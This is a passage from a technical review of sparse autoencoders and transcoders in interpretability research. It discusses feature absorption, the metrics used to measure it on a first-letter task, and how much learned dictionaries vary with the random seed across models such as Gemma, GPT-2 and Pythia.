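Since the proof relies on the L1 penalty, one might expect TopK dictionaries to be immune. *A is for Absorption* tests a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, an average of $k$ per input. This toy model has 12 features. The parent is present with probability 0.4, the child accompanies it 60% of the time, and the other ten occur independently with probability 0.15. With $k=2$ and no L1 term, the dictionary still showed clear absorption. (A figure caption gives $k$ as 12, evidently a misprint, since a budget of 12 would hardly constrain a dictionary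 for 12 features.)

This happens because an average of $0.4+0.24+10\times0.15=2.14$ features are present, which is more than the budget allows. A dictionary with one latent per feature therefore has to leave something out of the reconstruction. If the child latent also carries the parent's direction, the parent latent can stay off on 24% of inputs. The average number of latents needed then falls to 1.90, so the dictionary can reconstruct nearly everything within its budget.

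When both features are present and the budget excludes the parent latent, the weights in the proof leave a squared error of $(1-\delta)^2$. This error again falls gradually, from 1 without absorption to 0 with full absorption, so the reconstruction loss itself favours a larger $\delta$ whenever the budget is tight.

Raising L0, the average number of active latents per input, would relieve this pressure, but setting it too high also produces incorrect latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) compared toy dictionaries with an L0 below, equal to and above the average number of features present. Only the dictionary with the matching L0 learned the true features. When L0 was too high, some latents were correct and others mixed features together. They also estimate that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low.

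JumpReLU dictionaries can be trained with a penalty on the number of active latents, and full absorption saves exactly one latent each time parent and child occur together. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a threshold for this kind of penalty, but by "absorption" they mean nearly the opposite, a dictionary in which the general latent survives and the specific ones disappear. In their model each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. Suppose $k$ children are present and each active latent costs $\lambda$. One latent per child reconstructs the input exactly and costs $\lambda k$. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2k$. It is the cheaper option when

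$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

If $k=1$, no penalty is high enough to prevent absorption. This is the case for first letters, because a token such as "short" is only one word. The sparsest code is then a single child latent whose direction includes the parent's, which is full absorption in the original sense. A separate parent latent would double the number of active latents.

### Why better optimisation does not help

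In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) suggest that absorption could be an accident of training, which would make it easier to fix. They analyse the reconstruction error alone and prove that it has many partial minima, where no small change to only the encoder or only the decoder reduces the error. They also prove that if a latent can fire on every kind of dog, some encoder can produce a "dog" latent that omits Border Collies, which get their own latent. Training might get stuck at such a point. While training an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, they reinitialised latents that never fired to help it escape, and the final loss was lower.

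This may well explain some of the gaps in real dictionaries. But the simplified loss includes only inputs with a single feature present, so it leaves out the co-occurrence of parent and child that produces the toy results. The dog theorem shows that the pattern is possible but not that training favours it, and a lower loss after reinitialisation does not measure absorption.

Tang and colleagues also show that a dictionary can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any true feature, so the error alone cannot identify the right dictionary. The parent and child in the toy model are a small instance of this problem. Every value of $\delta$ reconstructs the data perfectly, and the sparsity penalty then selects the wrong value.

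In that situation the absorbed dictionary has a lower loss than the correct one, so a better optimiser will reach the absorbed one more reliably. More data won't help either, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this for a closely related fault, the mixing of correlated features when too few latents are allowed to be active. In a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, they allowed only 5 active latents. The true dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained dictionary, which had mixed latents, had an error of 2.73. In a smaller model, with 2 features present on average and 1.8 active latents allowed, they started training at the true dictionary, and training moved away from it. They also proved that the true dictionary is not a local minimum when too few active latents are allowed.

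Researchers often compare dictionaries by plotting reconstruction error against L0, but at a low L0 such a plot would rank the true dictionary below the trained one. Absorption creates the same bias, since the absorbed dictionary in the toy model reconstructs as well as the true one with fewer active latents. A remedy has to change the loss or restrict the weights, for example by forcing each latent's encoder and decoder to match.

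## Feature absorption in trained language models

To detect when a latent fails in a trained language model, we need a concept whose presence we can check without relying on the sparse dictionary. First letters are ideal because we can look up the first letter of every token in the vocabulary without ambiguity. They also give an exact hierarchy, since a latent for a single word always belongs under that word's first letter.

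A language model receives each token as a single unit, so it has to learn during training which letters the token contains. *A is for Absorption* reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, accurately names the first letter of tokens of any length, but its accuracy at spelling out whole words falls as the words get longer.

### The first-letter task

Each prompt contains a few solved examples and then an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". The researchers record the residual-stream activation at the token "dog". They train one linear probe per letter on 80% of the tokens and run their tests on the other 20%.

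To measure how strongly the model favours the right answer, they use logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. If $g[l]$ is the logit of capital letter $l$ and $y$ is the correct letter, the measure is

$$m = g[y]-\frac{1}{25}\sum_{l\neq y} g[l].$$

The ablation effect of a latent is the drop in $m$ when the latent's activation is set to zero. The researchers add the dictionary's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the dictionary does not itself change the model's output.

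For each letter, the researchers then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. One or two latents usually stood out, but they classified first letters less well than the probes in every dictionary. In dictionaries with a low L0, these latents rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many tokens with the right one. At a high L0, they missed few such tokens but often fired on the wrong letter. Missed tokens alone do not establish absorption, because a latent with too high a threshold would also miss some, so the researchers had to look at what the dictionary does on a token that the main latent misses.

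### The case of "short"

Latent 6510, in the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 of 0.81 as a classifier. In a sample prompt with several S words, it fires on all of them except "short". The probe classifies "short" as an S word and the model can spell it, so the activation contains the first-letter information that the latent fails to detect.

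Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word. The cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the "starts with S" probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of that of latent 6510. But two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the overlap is unlikely to be an accident. Latent 1085 also fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 (presumably measured on words where latent 6510 fires, since it does not fire on "short"). A latent's contribution along the probe is its activation times this similarity, so the two latents contribute about the same amount. The reconstruction of "short" therefore contains roughly the usual amount of "starts with S", but it comes from a latent that anyone would label "short".

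This arithmetic describes the reconstruction, and the model might not use that part of it, so the researchers ablated the latents one at a time. Removing latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. The model's answer depends on something that latent 1085 adds, but this could be the identity of the word, which later layers might use to look up the spelling.

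To rule this out, they removed the probe direction $p$ (scaled to unit length) from the latent's decoder direction $d$,

$$d' = d-(d\cdot p)\,p,$$

and repeated the ablation. The ablation now took away everything the latent adds except its component along the probe, and it no longer had a significant effect. The effect in the first ablation must therefore have come from that component. On "short", then, the model does use the "starts with S" direction, and the dictionary has stored it in the latent for the word.

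Ablating latent 6510 on this token would change nothing, because its activation is already zero. Interventions on the main latents seem to have uneven results. In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the model name a different first letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for a new one. With the best dictionaries, at layers 7 to 9, this worked well on average, but it had a complete effect on some tokens and none on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, though the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

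### The absorption rate

To count such cases automatically, the researchers first use k-sparse probes to find the main latents for each letter, so that a pair such as the lowercase and uppercase L latents counts as one concept. They then collect the tokens on which none of the main latents activate but the ordinary probe is correct, sampling 200 if there are more than that. For each token, they estimate the latents' ablation effects with integrated gradients, which sums the gradients of $m$ along a path from a baseline to the actual activations.

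They count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions. Its cosine similarity with the probe must be above 0.025, and its effect must exceed the runner-up's by at least 1.0. Then

$$\text{absorption rate}=\frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

They chose both thresholds by inspecting examples. The similarity threshold is mainly a quick filter, and they expect any value between 0 and 0.05 to work about equally well. Absorbing latents usually had a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. The chosen threshold is barely above the similarity of two random directions, so the absorption rate depends mostly on the ablation test. For that test, they consider any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 reasonable.

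This definition is deliberately conservative. It requires the main latents not to fire at all, so it excludes partial absorption, such as when the parent latent fires at 0.22 instead of 1.00 in one of the toy experiments. It also requires one latent to dominate, so it excludes cases where several latents share the parent's direction.

In Gemma-2-2B the metric also stops working after layer 17. At around layer 18, attention copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where the model gives its answer. Changing the activation at the word then has little effect on the answer, so the metric would be almost zero for any dictionary. The researchers believe that absorption continues in the later layers, but they can't show with this test that the model uses the absorbed direction there.

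### Partial and shared absorption

In *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) revised the metric to cover these cases. When they inspected dictionaries by hand, they often found main latents that still fired weakly while several other latents compensated. They replaced the ablation test with a method that works at any layer and measures how much each latent contributes along the probe direction.

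Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents along the probe, and $A$ the total contribution of the absorbing latents. If the probe classifies the token correctly and $M$ is less than the activation's own projection onto the probe, the token's score is

$$\frac{A}{A+M},$$

provided that the absorbing latents also account for a minimum share of the projection. Otherwise the score is 0. The dictionary's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. (Published charts show 1 minus this average, so that higher is better.)

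For "short", $M$ is zero and the score is 1. In the toy example with a parent activation of 0.22, the child latent supplies the missing 0.78 of the parent's direction, so the score is 0.78, assuming the probe points exactly along the parent.

The revised score is less strict about what counts as an absorbing latent. In the settings that Karvonen and colleagues list, the minimum share is 0, the minimum cosine similarity is −1, and the number of absorbing latents can be as large as the dictionary, so any other active latent with a positive contribution counts. Small accidental overlaps could add up to a positive score in a dictionary with little real absorption, and without an ablation there is no evidence that the model uses the contributions. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes the same evaluation with a minimum similarity of 0.025 and a minimum share of 0.4. Scores with the same name may therefore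 not be comparable across papers.

### How common absorption is

*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every language-model dictionary it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0, with no obvious pattern by layer. It varied widely between letters, and the letters most affected differed from one dictionary to the next. The paper also found absorption in dictionaries trained for the study on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with both L1 and TopK training.

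They give these rates only as plots. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports exact figures on two measures for dictionaries trained on a Gemma model. The first, which needs no probe, is the share of a letter's tokens on which a more specific latent fires and no main latent does. The second uses a probe to check whether another latent carries the letter's direction in place of the main ones. In the table, "ReLU" means the standard dictionaries with an L1 penalty.

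| Dictionary | L0 | Only a specific latent fires | Absorbed, by probe | Precision of main latent | F1 of main latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4k latents | 40 | 2% | 4% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| TopK, 65k latents | 40 | 35% | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| TopK, 65k latents | 160 | 4% | 3% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| TopK, 65k latents | 640 | 0% | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| ReLU, 65k latents | 187 | 3% | 12% | 0.56 | 0.59 |

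At an L0 of 40, increasing the dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents raised absorption on the probe measure from 4% to 41%. In the larger dictionary, raising L0 to 160 lowered it to 3%. Dictionaries in the common range of L0 can therefore have severe absorption or very little, and a researcher who downloads one can't assume either.

The dictionary with an L0 of 640 has no absorption but is the worst of the five. Its main latent for a letter typically fires on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters. A latent this broad usually fires when a more specific one does, so almost nothing counts as absorbed. An absorption rate therefore means little unless the main latent's precision is reported with it.

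The two measures had a correlation of 0.975 across the TopK dictionaries, so labels and activations may be enough to estimate absorption in that design. In the ReLU dictionary, however, the probe measure's estimate of absorption was four times as high as the simpler measure's.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven architectures by training more than 200 dictionaries on the same data in the same order. ReLU dictionaries had the worst absorption scores. The table also shows more absorption in the ReLU dictionary (12%) than in the TopK dictionary with a similar L0 (3%). Among the others, p-annealing consistently had better absorption scores than the Gated design. P-annealing gradually moves the L1 penalty closer to a count of active latents, while the Gated design separates whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires. The Gated dictionaries preserved more of the model's next-token performance,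 so a researcher choosing between the two on that basis would have picked the one with more absorption. Matryoshka dictionaries, which have a hierarchical design, had the best absorption scores.

As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction improved and individual latents became easier for language models to describe, but absorption got worse in every architecture, though only slightly in Matryoshka. Wider dictionaries also had more absorption in Gemma Scope, which includes dictionaries of up to a million latents, for both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The results for Pythia-160M differed substantially. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the model handles concepts such as spelling less well, which would make the test unreliable for very small models.

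### Limits of the spelling task

Absorbing latents can be broader than the single-word latent in the "short" example. Zhang and colleagues identified 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 dictionaries, and about half of the tokens on which these latents fired did not start with the letter in question. In the smallest dictionary in the table, the main S latent missed 682 test tokens, of which 486 were absorbed. One latent absorbed 306 of those 486, and it fired on 4,379 tokens in all, far too many for a latent that stands for one word.

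Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorbing latents are not child concepts. Their better evidence is that these latents also fire on tokens that don't start with the letter, since a true child of "starts with S" should never fire on a word that starts with B. They also point out that none of these latents fires only where the main latent does, but this is expected, because a latent is called absorbing when it fires where the main latent is silent. Some of these latents may represent concepts that only tend to occur with a letter, and imperfect co-occurrence also produced absorption in the toy model, though more weakly. Others may respond to several unrelated things. Either way, the exact parent-child hierarchy probably explains only part of what the metrics count.

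Main latents also fail to fire for different reasons in different dictionary designs. A TopK latent can have a positive input and still be set to zero because other latents have larger inputs. In TopK dictionaries with 20 active latents, the main latent's input was positive on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a specific latent fired, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. The encoder still detected the letter, but too weakly for the main latent to be among the 20 kept. Latents in a ReLU dictionary don't compete this way, so one fails to fire only when its input is zero or less.

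Even when the true first letter is known, the model or the dictionary may not use exactly that concept. Across 36 dictionaries and 26 letters, Zhang and colleagues looked for the latent that best covers each letter. It matched the letter closely in only 5% of cases. In 55% it covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens in total, and the extra tokens tended to have the letter near the beginning. The tokens these latents missed were mostly not English, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", and the model represented their first letter weakly. Requiring the probe to succeed keeps most such tokens out of the absorption rate.

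The rates also don't measure how often absorption occurs in ordinary text, because the tests draw tokens from the vocabulary and count rare ones as much as common ones. The rate in ordinary text could be higher, since common words are more likely to have their own latents. The rate for concepts other than first letters could well be lower. Every English word has a first letter, so each letter has thousands of possible children, and few other concepts have so many or such a strict hierarchy.

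### Other concepts and other dictionaries

The most direct evidence beyond spelling comes from images. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of SAE on the outputs of two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and on the image representations inside Gemma-4 E2B. Because they had no labels, they treated one latent as the parent of another if it was usually active whenever the other was. For example, a "tennis" latent would be the parent of a "tennis racket" latent.

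In hard absorption, the parent feature is silent while the child fires. In soft absorption, both fire, but the parent fires more weakly when the child fires more strongly. Standard TopK dictionaries contained sensible hierarchies, but the strength of a parent had little consistent relationship with the strength of its children. Soft absorption persisted even in designs that reduced hard absorption, and the results were similar for all three image models.

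This is good evidence that general and specific latents interfere with each other outside spelling, but it does not give a rate that can be compared with those for letters. The method misses the worst cases of hard absorption, because a parent latent that often fails to fire when its child fires would not be identified as its parent. It also has no probe to measure how strongly the general concept is present. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that a picture of an egg may reasonably activate "egg" more than "chicken".

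For text, absorption rates appear to have been published only for spelling. Karvonen and colleagues expect absorption in pairs such as India and Asia, or pigs and mammals, but they measured only first letters. The closest result is probably from Peng and colleagues, who found that general latents for geography and species sometimes disappeared and returned as dictionaries grew. They did not check whether specific latents had taken over the general direction.

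The evidence on MLPs, which matters most for attribution graphs, is thin. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found no sign of absorption in the SAEs they trained on MLPs. They doubt this result because researchers had developed the metric mostly on the residual stream, and it may not suit MLPs. One plausible reason is that an MLP's output contains only what one layer adds to the residual stream. If that layer adds nothing about the first letter, the probe has little to detect, and a low score doesn't show how the dictionary handles the hierarchies that are present. Many of their experiments also used Pythia-160M, the model on which Karvonen and colleagues got such different results.

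No one appears to have published an absorption rate for transcoders, cross-layer or otherwise. The loss calculation gives us reason to expect absorption in them, but we don't know how much, and we can't assume the figures for residual-stream SAEs apply.

*A is for Absorption* warns that latents may be unreliable for tracking safety-relevant concepts such as bias or deceptive behaviour, but there appears to be no published measurement of absorption for either. Such a measurement would be hard to make with present methods because there is no vocabulary list for identifying which activations involve deception. Researchers would have to train the probe on examples they had labelled or constructed themselves. If the probe fired and the "deception" latent did not, they would still have to work out which was wrong.

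## How much a dictionary depends on its random seed

Each absorption rate in the last section describes a single dictionary. Training starts from random encoder and decoder weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Changing the seed produces a different dictionary, even with the same model, data and settings. A circuit traced with the first dictionary may contain nodes that the second has no latents for, so it matters how many latents would reappear if the training were repeated with a new seed.

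### Matching the latents of two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order. Shuffling them along with their weights leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so latent 6510 in one run does not correspond to latent 6510 in another. Researchers have to match latents across runs by their directions.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching. If the two dictionaries have unit-length decoder directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$, it picks the reordering $\pi$ that maximises

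$$\sum_i d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)} .$$

A simpler rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents share a neighbour. Suppose two latents in the first dictionary have similarities of 0.95 and 0.80 with latent B in the second, and of 0.30 and 0.20 with latent C. The simpler rule matches both to B. The Hungarian algorithm must match one of them to C, and it pairs the second with C because $0.95+0.20$ is more than $0.30+0.80$. That second latent then counts as unmatched, although it closely resembles B.

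In practice such cases are rare. Paulo and Belrose found about the same number of matches with either rule. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that about 98% of the latents matched by at least one rule were matched by both.

Both papers require a cosine similarity of about 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees. This is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space would have a similarity of only about 0.15. But two latents that meet this threshold can still differ considerably.

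The choice of weights to compare probably matters more than the matching rule. In their 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared only if it gets the same partner and passes the threshold both times, and they call the rest orphan latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, a test that is easier to pass. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose and a strict measure.

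*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a dictionary identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data would yield approximately the same directions and activations, apart from order and sign. It treats this as a prerequisite for recovering the model's true features, because two dictionaries that disagree cannot both be right. Agreement between runs does not prove that a dictionary is right, however, because different seeds may well lead to the same mistake, such as absorption, which training for sparsity favours.

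### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order each time. Two runs with different seeds shared 42% of their latents. Most matched latents were either similar to each other or largely unrelated. Dictionaries with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

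The share of latents unique to one dictionary falls slowly as more runs are added. Among nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The fitted curve levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents would never recur, though nine runs are not many to extrapolate from.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries, enough to estimate a separate reappearance rate for each latent. These were TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents and $k=64$, trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For latent $i$ in one run, the rate is the fraction of the other 95 runs that contain a match:

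$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\!\left[\max_j\ d_i\cdot d^{(r)}_j\ \ge 0.7\right].$$

The average rate was about 0.75. A latent counts as stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By these thresholds, 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The remaining 38% must reappear in roughly 60% of runs on average to produce the overall mean. Another table in the paper gives 44.7% and 8.0% for what looks like the same setting, so these percentages are approximate.

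Paulo and Belrose's 42% corresponds to the average rate of 0.75, not to the 52.2%, because their shared fraction is the chance that a latent recurs in one other run. The gap is therefore larger than the difference between 42% and 52.2%. Part of it probably comes from the requirement that encoders match too. The dictionaries also differ in size, training text and place in the model. The amount of training cannot explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose used eight times as many tokens and longer training increases overlap. Pythia itself is not an obvious cause either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained 32,768-latent dictionaries on the residual stream of a version of Pythia-160M, and at layer 7 about 57% of the latents were stable.

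Both papers keep the order of the training data fixed, so their figures show only the effect of changing the starting weights. Two teams working independently would also use different data.

### Sparsity, architecture, size and training time

In the GPT-2 experiments the type of dictionary made a large difference:

| Dictionary | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
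| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU dictionaries are the most reproducible but reconstruct worst. Leask and colleagues used ReLU dictionaries, which fits the high overlap they found between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size. JumpReLU does better than TopK on this trade-off. At an L0 of 93, it explains as much variance as TopK does at 80, with a third as many unstable latents.

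Raising $k$ makes TopK dictionaries less stable, presumably because a larger $k$ allows more ways of composing the same activation. Paulo and Belrose found the same effect on Pythia. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and almost none at $k=256$.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger dictionaries depend more on the seed. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable fraction from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. The unstable fraction also varied with depth in GPT-2, where 22% of latents in the smaller dictionaries were unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10.

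Longer training reduces instability only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens in their main setting. As the data increased, the unstable fraction fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable fraction kept rising slowly.

*Position* (2025) is more optimistic than most of this work, arguing that researchers can reach high consistency by choosing the architecture and training procedure carefully. The table shows that a good part of the instability comes from the TopK recipe. But ReLU's consistency comes with worse reconstruction, and about 40% of JumpReLU latents still don't meet the standard for stability.

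### Orphan latents can have good labels

Paulo and Belrose tested whether orphan latents are just noise that an analyst could discard for lack of a sensible label. They had a language model label each latent and then use the label to predict which texts activate it. The labels scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Latents that recurred in more runs tended to score higher, but some that appeared in only one run also scored well.

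One such latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 to it and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example because the contrast was extreme. They conclude that any single run misses some interpretable latents.

However, a good label is weaker evidence than it seems. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their training on a GPT-2 with random weights, and many of the latents still got high label scores even though the network had learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had already found the same. A random network still receives real text, so its activations reflect which words are present, and a latent that responds to a few particular words is easy to label. Reappearance rates did distinguish the two models. With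 random weights, the stable fraction fell sharply and most latents were unstable, across a wide range of similarity thresholds. A latent's recurrence therefore provides information about the trained model that its label doesn't, though it does not show that the model uses the latent's direction.

Stable and unstable latents in the trained GPT-2 also tend to represent different things. Many unstable latents respond to spelling patterns, such as words beginning with "Tor", while stable ones more often respond to phrases, such as "so as to", and grammatical roles. Among latents with reasonably good labels, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy on a test set of 100.

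An analyst with one dictionary can make a fair guess at which latents would recur with a different random seed. The classifier in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* does this using six statistics from a single run, including how often a latent fires. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time.

Seed dependence also matters for the absorption results, which come almost entirely from studying first-letter features. Spelling latents seem to be among the less reproducible ones in a dictionary, so the tokens on which a "starts with S" latent fails could well change from seed to seed, even if the overall absorption rate stays the same.

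### Transcoders and the neurons they rediscover

The overlap between runs can be much lower for transcoders, which attribution graphs use. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with $k=64$ and sizes from about 32,000 to a million latents. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a similarity above 0.7 with those of a latent in the other run.

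They also compared each latent with the MLP's own neurons. A neuron in this MLP can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and it responds to a different input direction in each case, so they count the 10,240 neurons as 20,480 units. A latent matches a unit if its encoder resembles the unit's input direction and its decoder resembles the unit's output direction, again with a threshold of 0.7.

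| Transcoder size | Shared latents | Latents that match a neuron | Both | Activations from shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9.8k | 8.1k | 7.6k | 29.6% |
| 65k | 13.0k | 10.2k | 9.6k | 24.9% |
| 128k | 16.5k | 11.8k | 11.1k | 21.6% |
| 256k | 20.4k | 14.2k | 12.6k | 20.4% |
| 1M | 22.0k | 11.5k | 10.5k | 13.7% |

Increasing the number of latents in a transcoder 32-fold only slightly more than doubles the number that two runs share, so the shared fraction of the dictionary falls from 30% to 2%. At the smallest size, 78% of the shared latents match a single neuron, and at a million latents just under half do. The shared latents are therefore largely ones that researchers could have read off the model's weights without training a transcoder.

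The neuron-matching latents also account for most of the resemblance between a transcoder and the MLP it replaces. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing their Jacobians, the matrices of how a small change in each input changes each output. For a public transcoder at the same layer, the similarity was about 0.3. The neuron-matching latents alone gave the same value, and all the others together gave about 0.05. In attribution graphs for nearly all the public transcoders they tested, at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers match a neuron.

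Some of the other latents are still useful because they detect concepts that no single neuron isolates. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best unit for each of 1,500 two-word phrases in Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder latent's strongest example contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with 0% for neurons.

The pattern is also weaker outside TopK. A JumpReLU transcoder with about 262,000 latents had 67,000 shared latents, of which at most 13,000 could match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the rest, and most of the public transcoders they examined are JumpReLU. Their TopK training used only about half a billion tokens (15,000 steps of 32,768 tokens), a sixteenth of what Paulo and Belrose used, so longer training might well raise the overlap.

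Two ordinary SAEs trained on the same MLP's output, with about 262,000 latents each, shared only 4.8% of their latents. The low overlap therefore does not seem to come from predicting an MLP's output from its input.

### Many optima and the starting point

Paulo and Belrose attribute seed instability to the many local optima of the loss. Training settles into one near its starting point. They suggest that TopK makes this worse because its output jumps when one latent replaces another among the $k$ largest. Even so, they had expected the optima to share more latents.

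The transcoders give direct evidence that some latents retain part of their random initialization. Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the initial weights of two TopK transcoders and compared them with the trained ones. Latents that match a neuron ended with encoder directions nearly perpendicular to their initial ones. For the other latents, the median similarity between the initial and final encoder directions was 0.48, and some had hardly moved. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most latents that still fired had moved far from their initial directions, including those that match no neuron.

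The DeepMind interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, the source of much of the absorption evidence. If two of these dictionaries contain similar latents, part of the similarity could come from their common starting weights. Paulo and Belrose raise this doubt about earlier work that matched Gemma Scope latents across layers. Starting weights may affect Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs less than they affect TopK SAEs, but researchers can't use the collection to estimate how much a dictionary depends on its seed, because the seed never varies.

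There might still be a unique correct dictionary that training fails to find. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reviews the classical conditions that would guarantee uniqueness. One of them limits the similarity between any two decoder directions to roughly $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of active latents. With 64 active latents, that limit is about 0.016. But any set of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions includes a pair with a similarity of at least 0.035 in absolute value, so the GPT-2 dictionaries cannot meet the condition. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so they might still be unique, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it.

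### Several bases for one subspace

Two dictionaries can also have different latents but cover the same part of the activation space, just as infinitely many pairs of axes can span the same plane. If many of a model's features lie in one small subspace, dictionaries trained with different seeds may cover it with different directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 80 features point in general directions and 20 lie in a single plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspace these latents spanned was still more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

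Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain the missing matches. The learned latents must also point partly out of the plane, presumably because they mix in some of the other 80 features. If they lay in the plane and covered it, nearly all of them would have had a match, because four evenly spaced directions are enough to put every direction in the plane within 45 degrees of one of them, which gives a cosine similarity above the 0.7 threshold.

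In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupy a recognisable region. A classifier trained on one run to identify them by their decoder directions worked almost as well on other runs, with an F1 of about 0.7. The leading directions among one run's unstable latents also captured those of other runs well. But measured by effective rank, the unstable latents spread over about 60% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones, and subspaces that large overlap a good deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues present the low-rank account as one mechanism that can produce instability, and do not claim that it produces all of it.

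Concepts that form curves, such as the days of the week, could have the same effect. If training places latents along a loop, their positions may depend on the seed. With enough latents on the loop, neighbouring positions would still count as matches, so the threshold could fail to detect this instability.

### Absorption and instability pull in different directions

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed instability, because the two respond differently to the same changes. A lower L0 and longer training make absorption worse but make dictionaries more reproducible. Only a larger dictionary makes both problems worse, and not in every model. Of the architectures in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, ReLU dictionaries had the worst absorption scores, yet they are the most stable across seeds. Shabalin and Piotrowski also report that absorption does not appear in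 their transcoders by default, even though two runs learn so few of the same features.

This is good evidence against a common cause, but it makes L0 harder to choose when training a dictionary. A higher L0 sharply reduced absorption in the large TopK dictionaries that Zhang and colleagues tested, but the seed experiments suggest that another run would then reproduce fewer latents.

### Whether unstable latents matter

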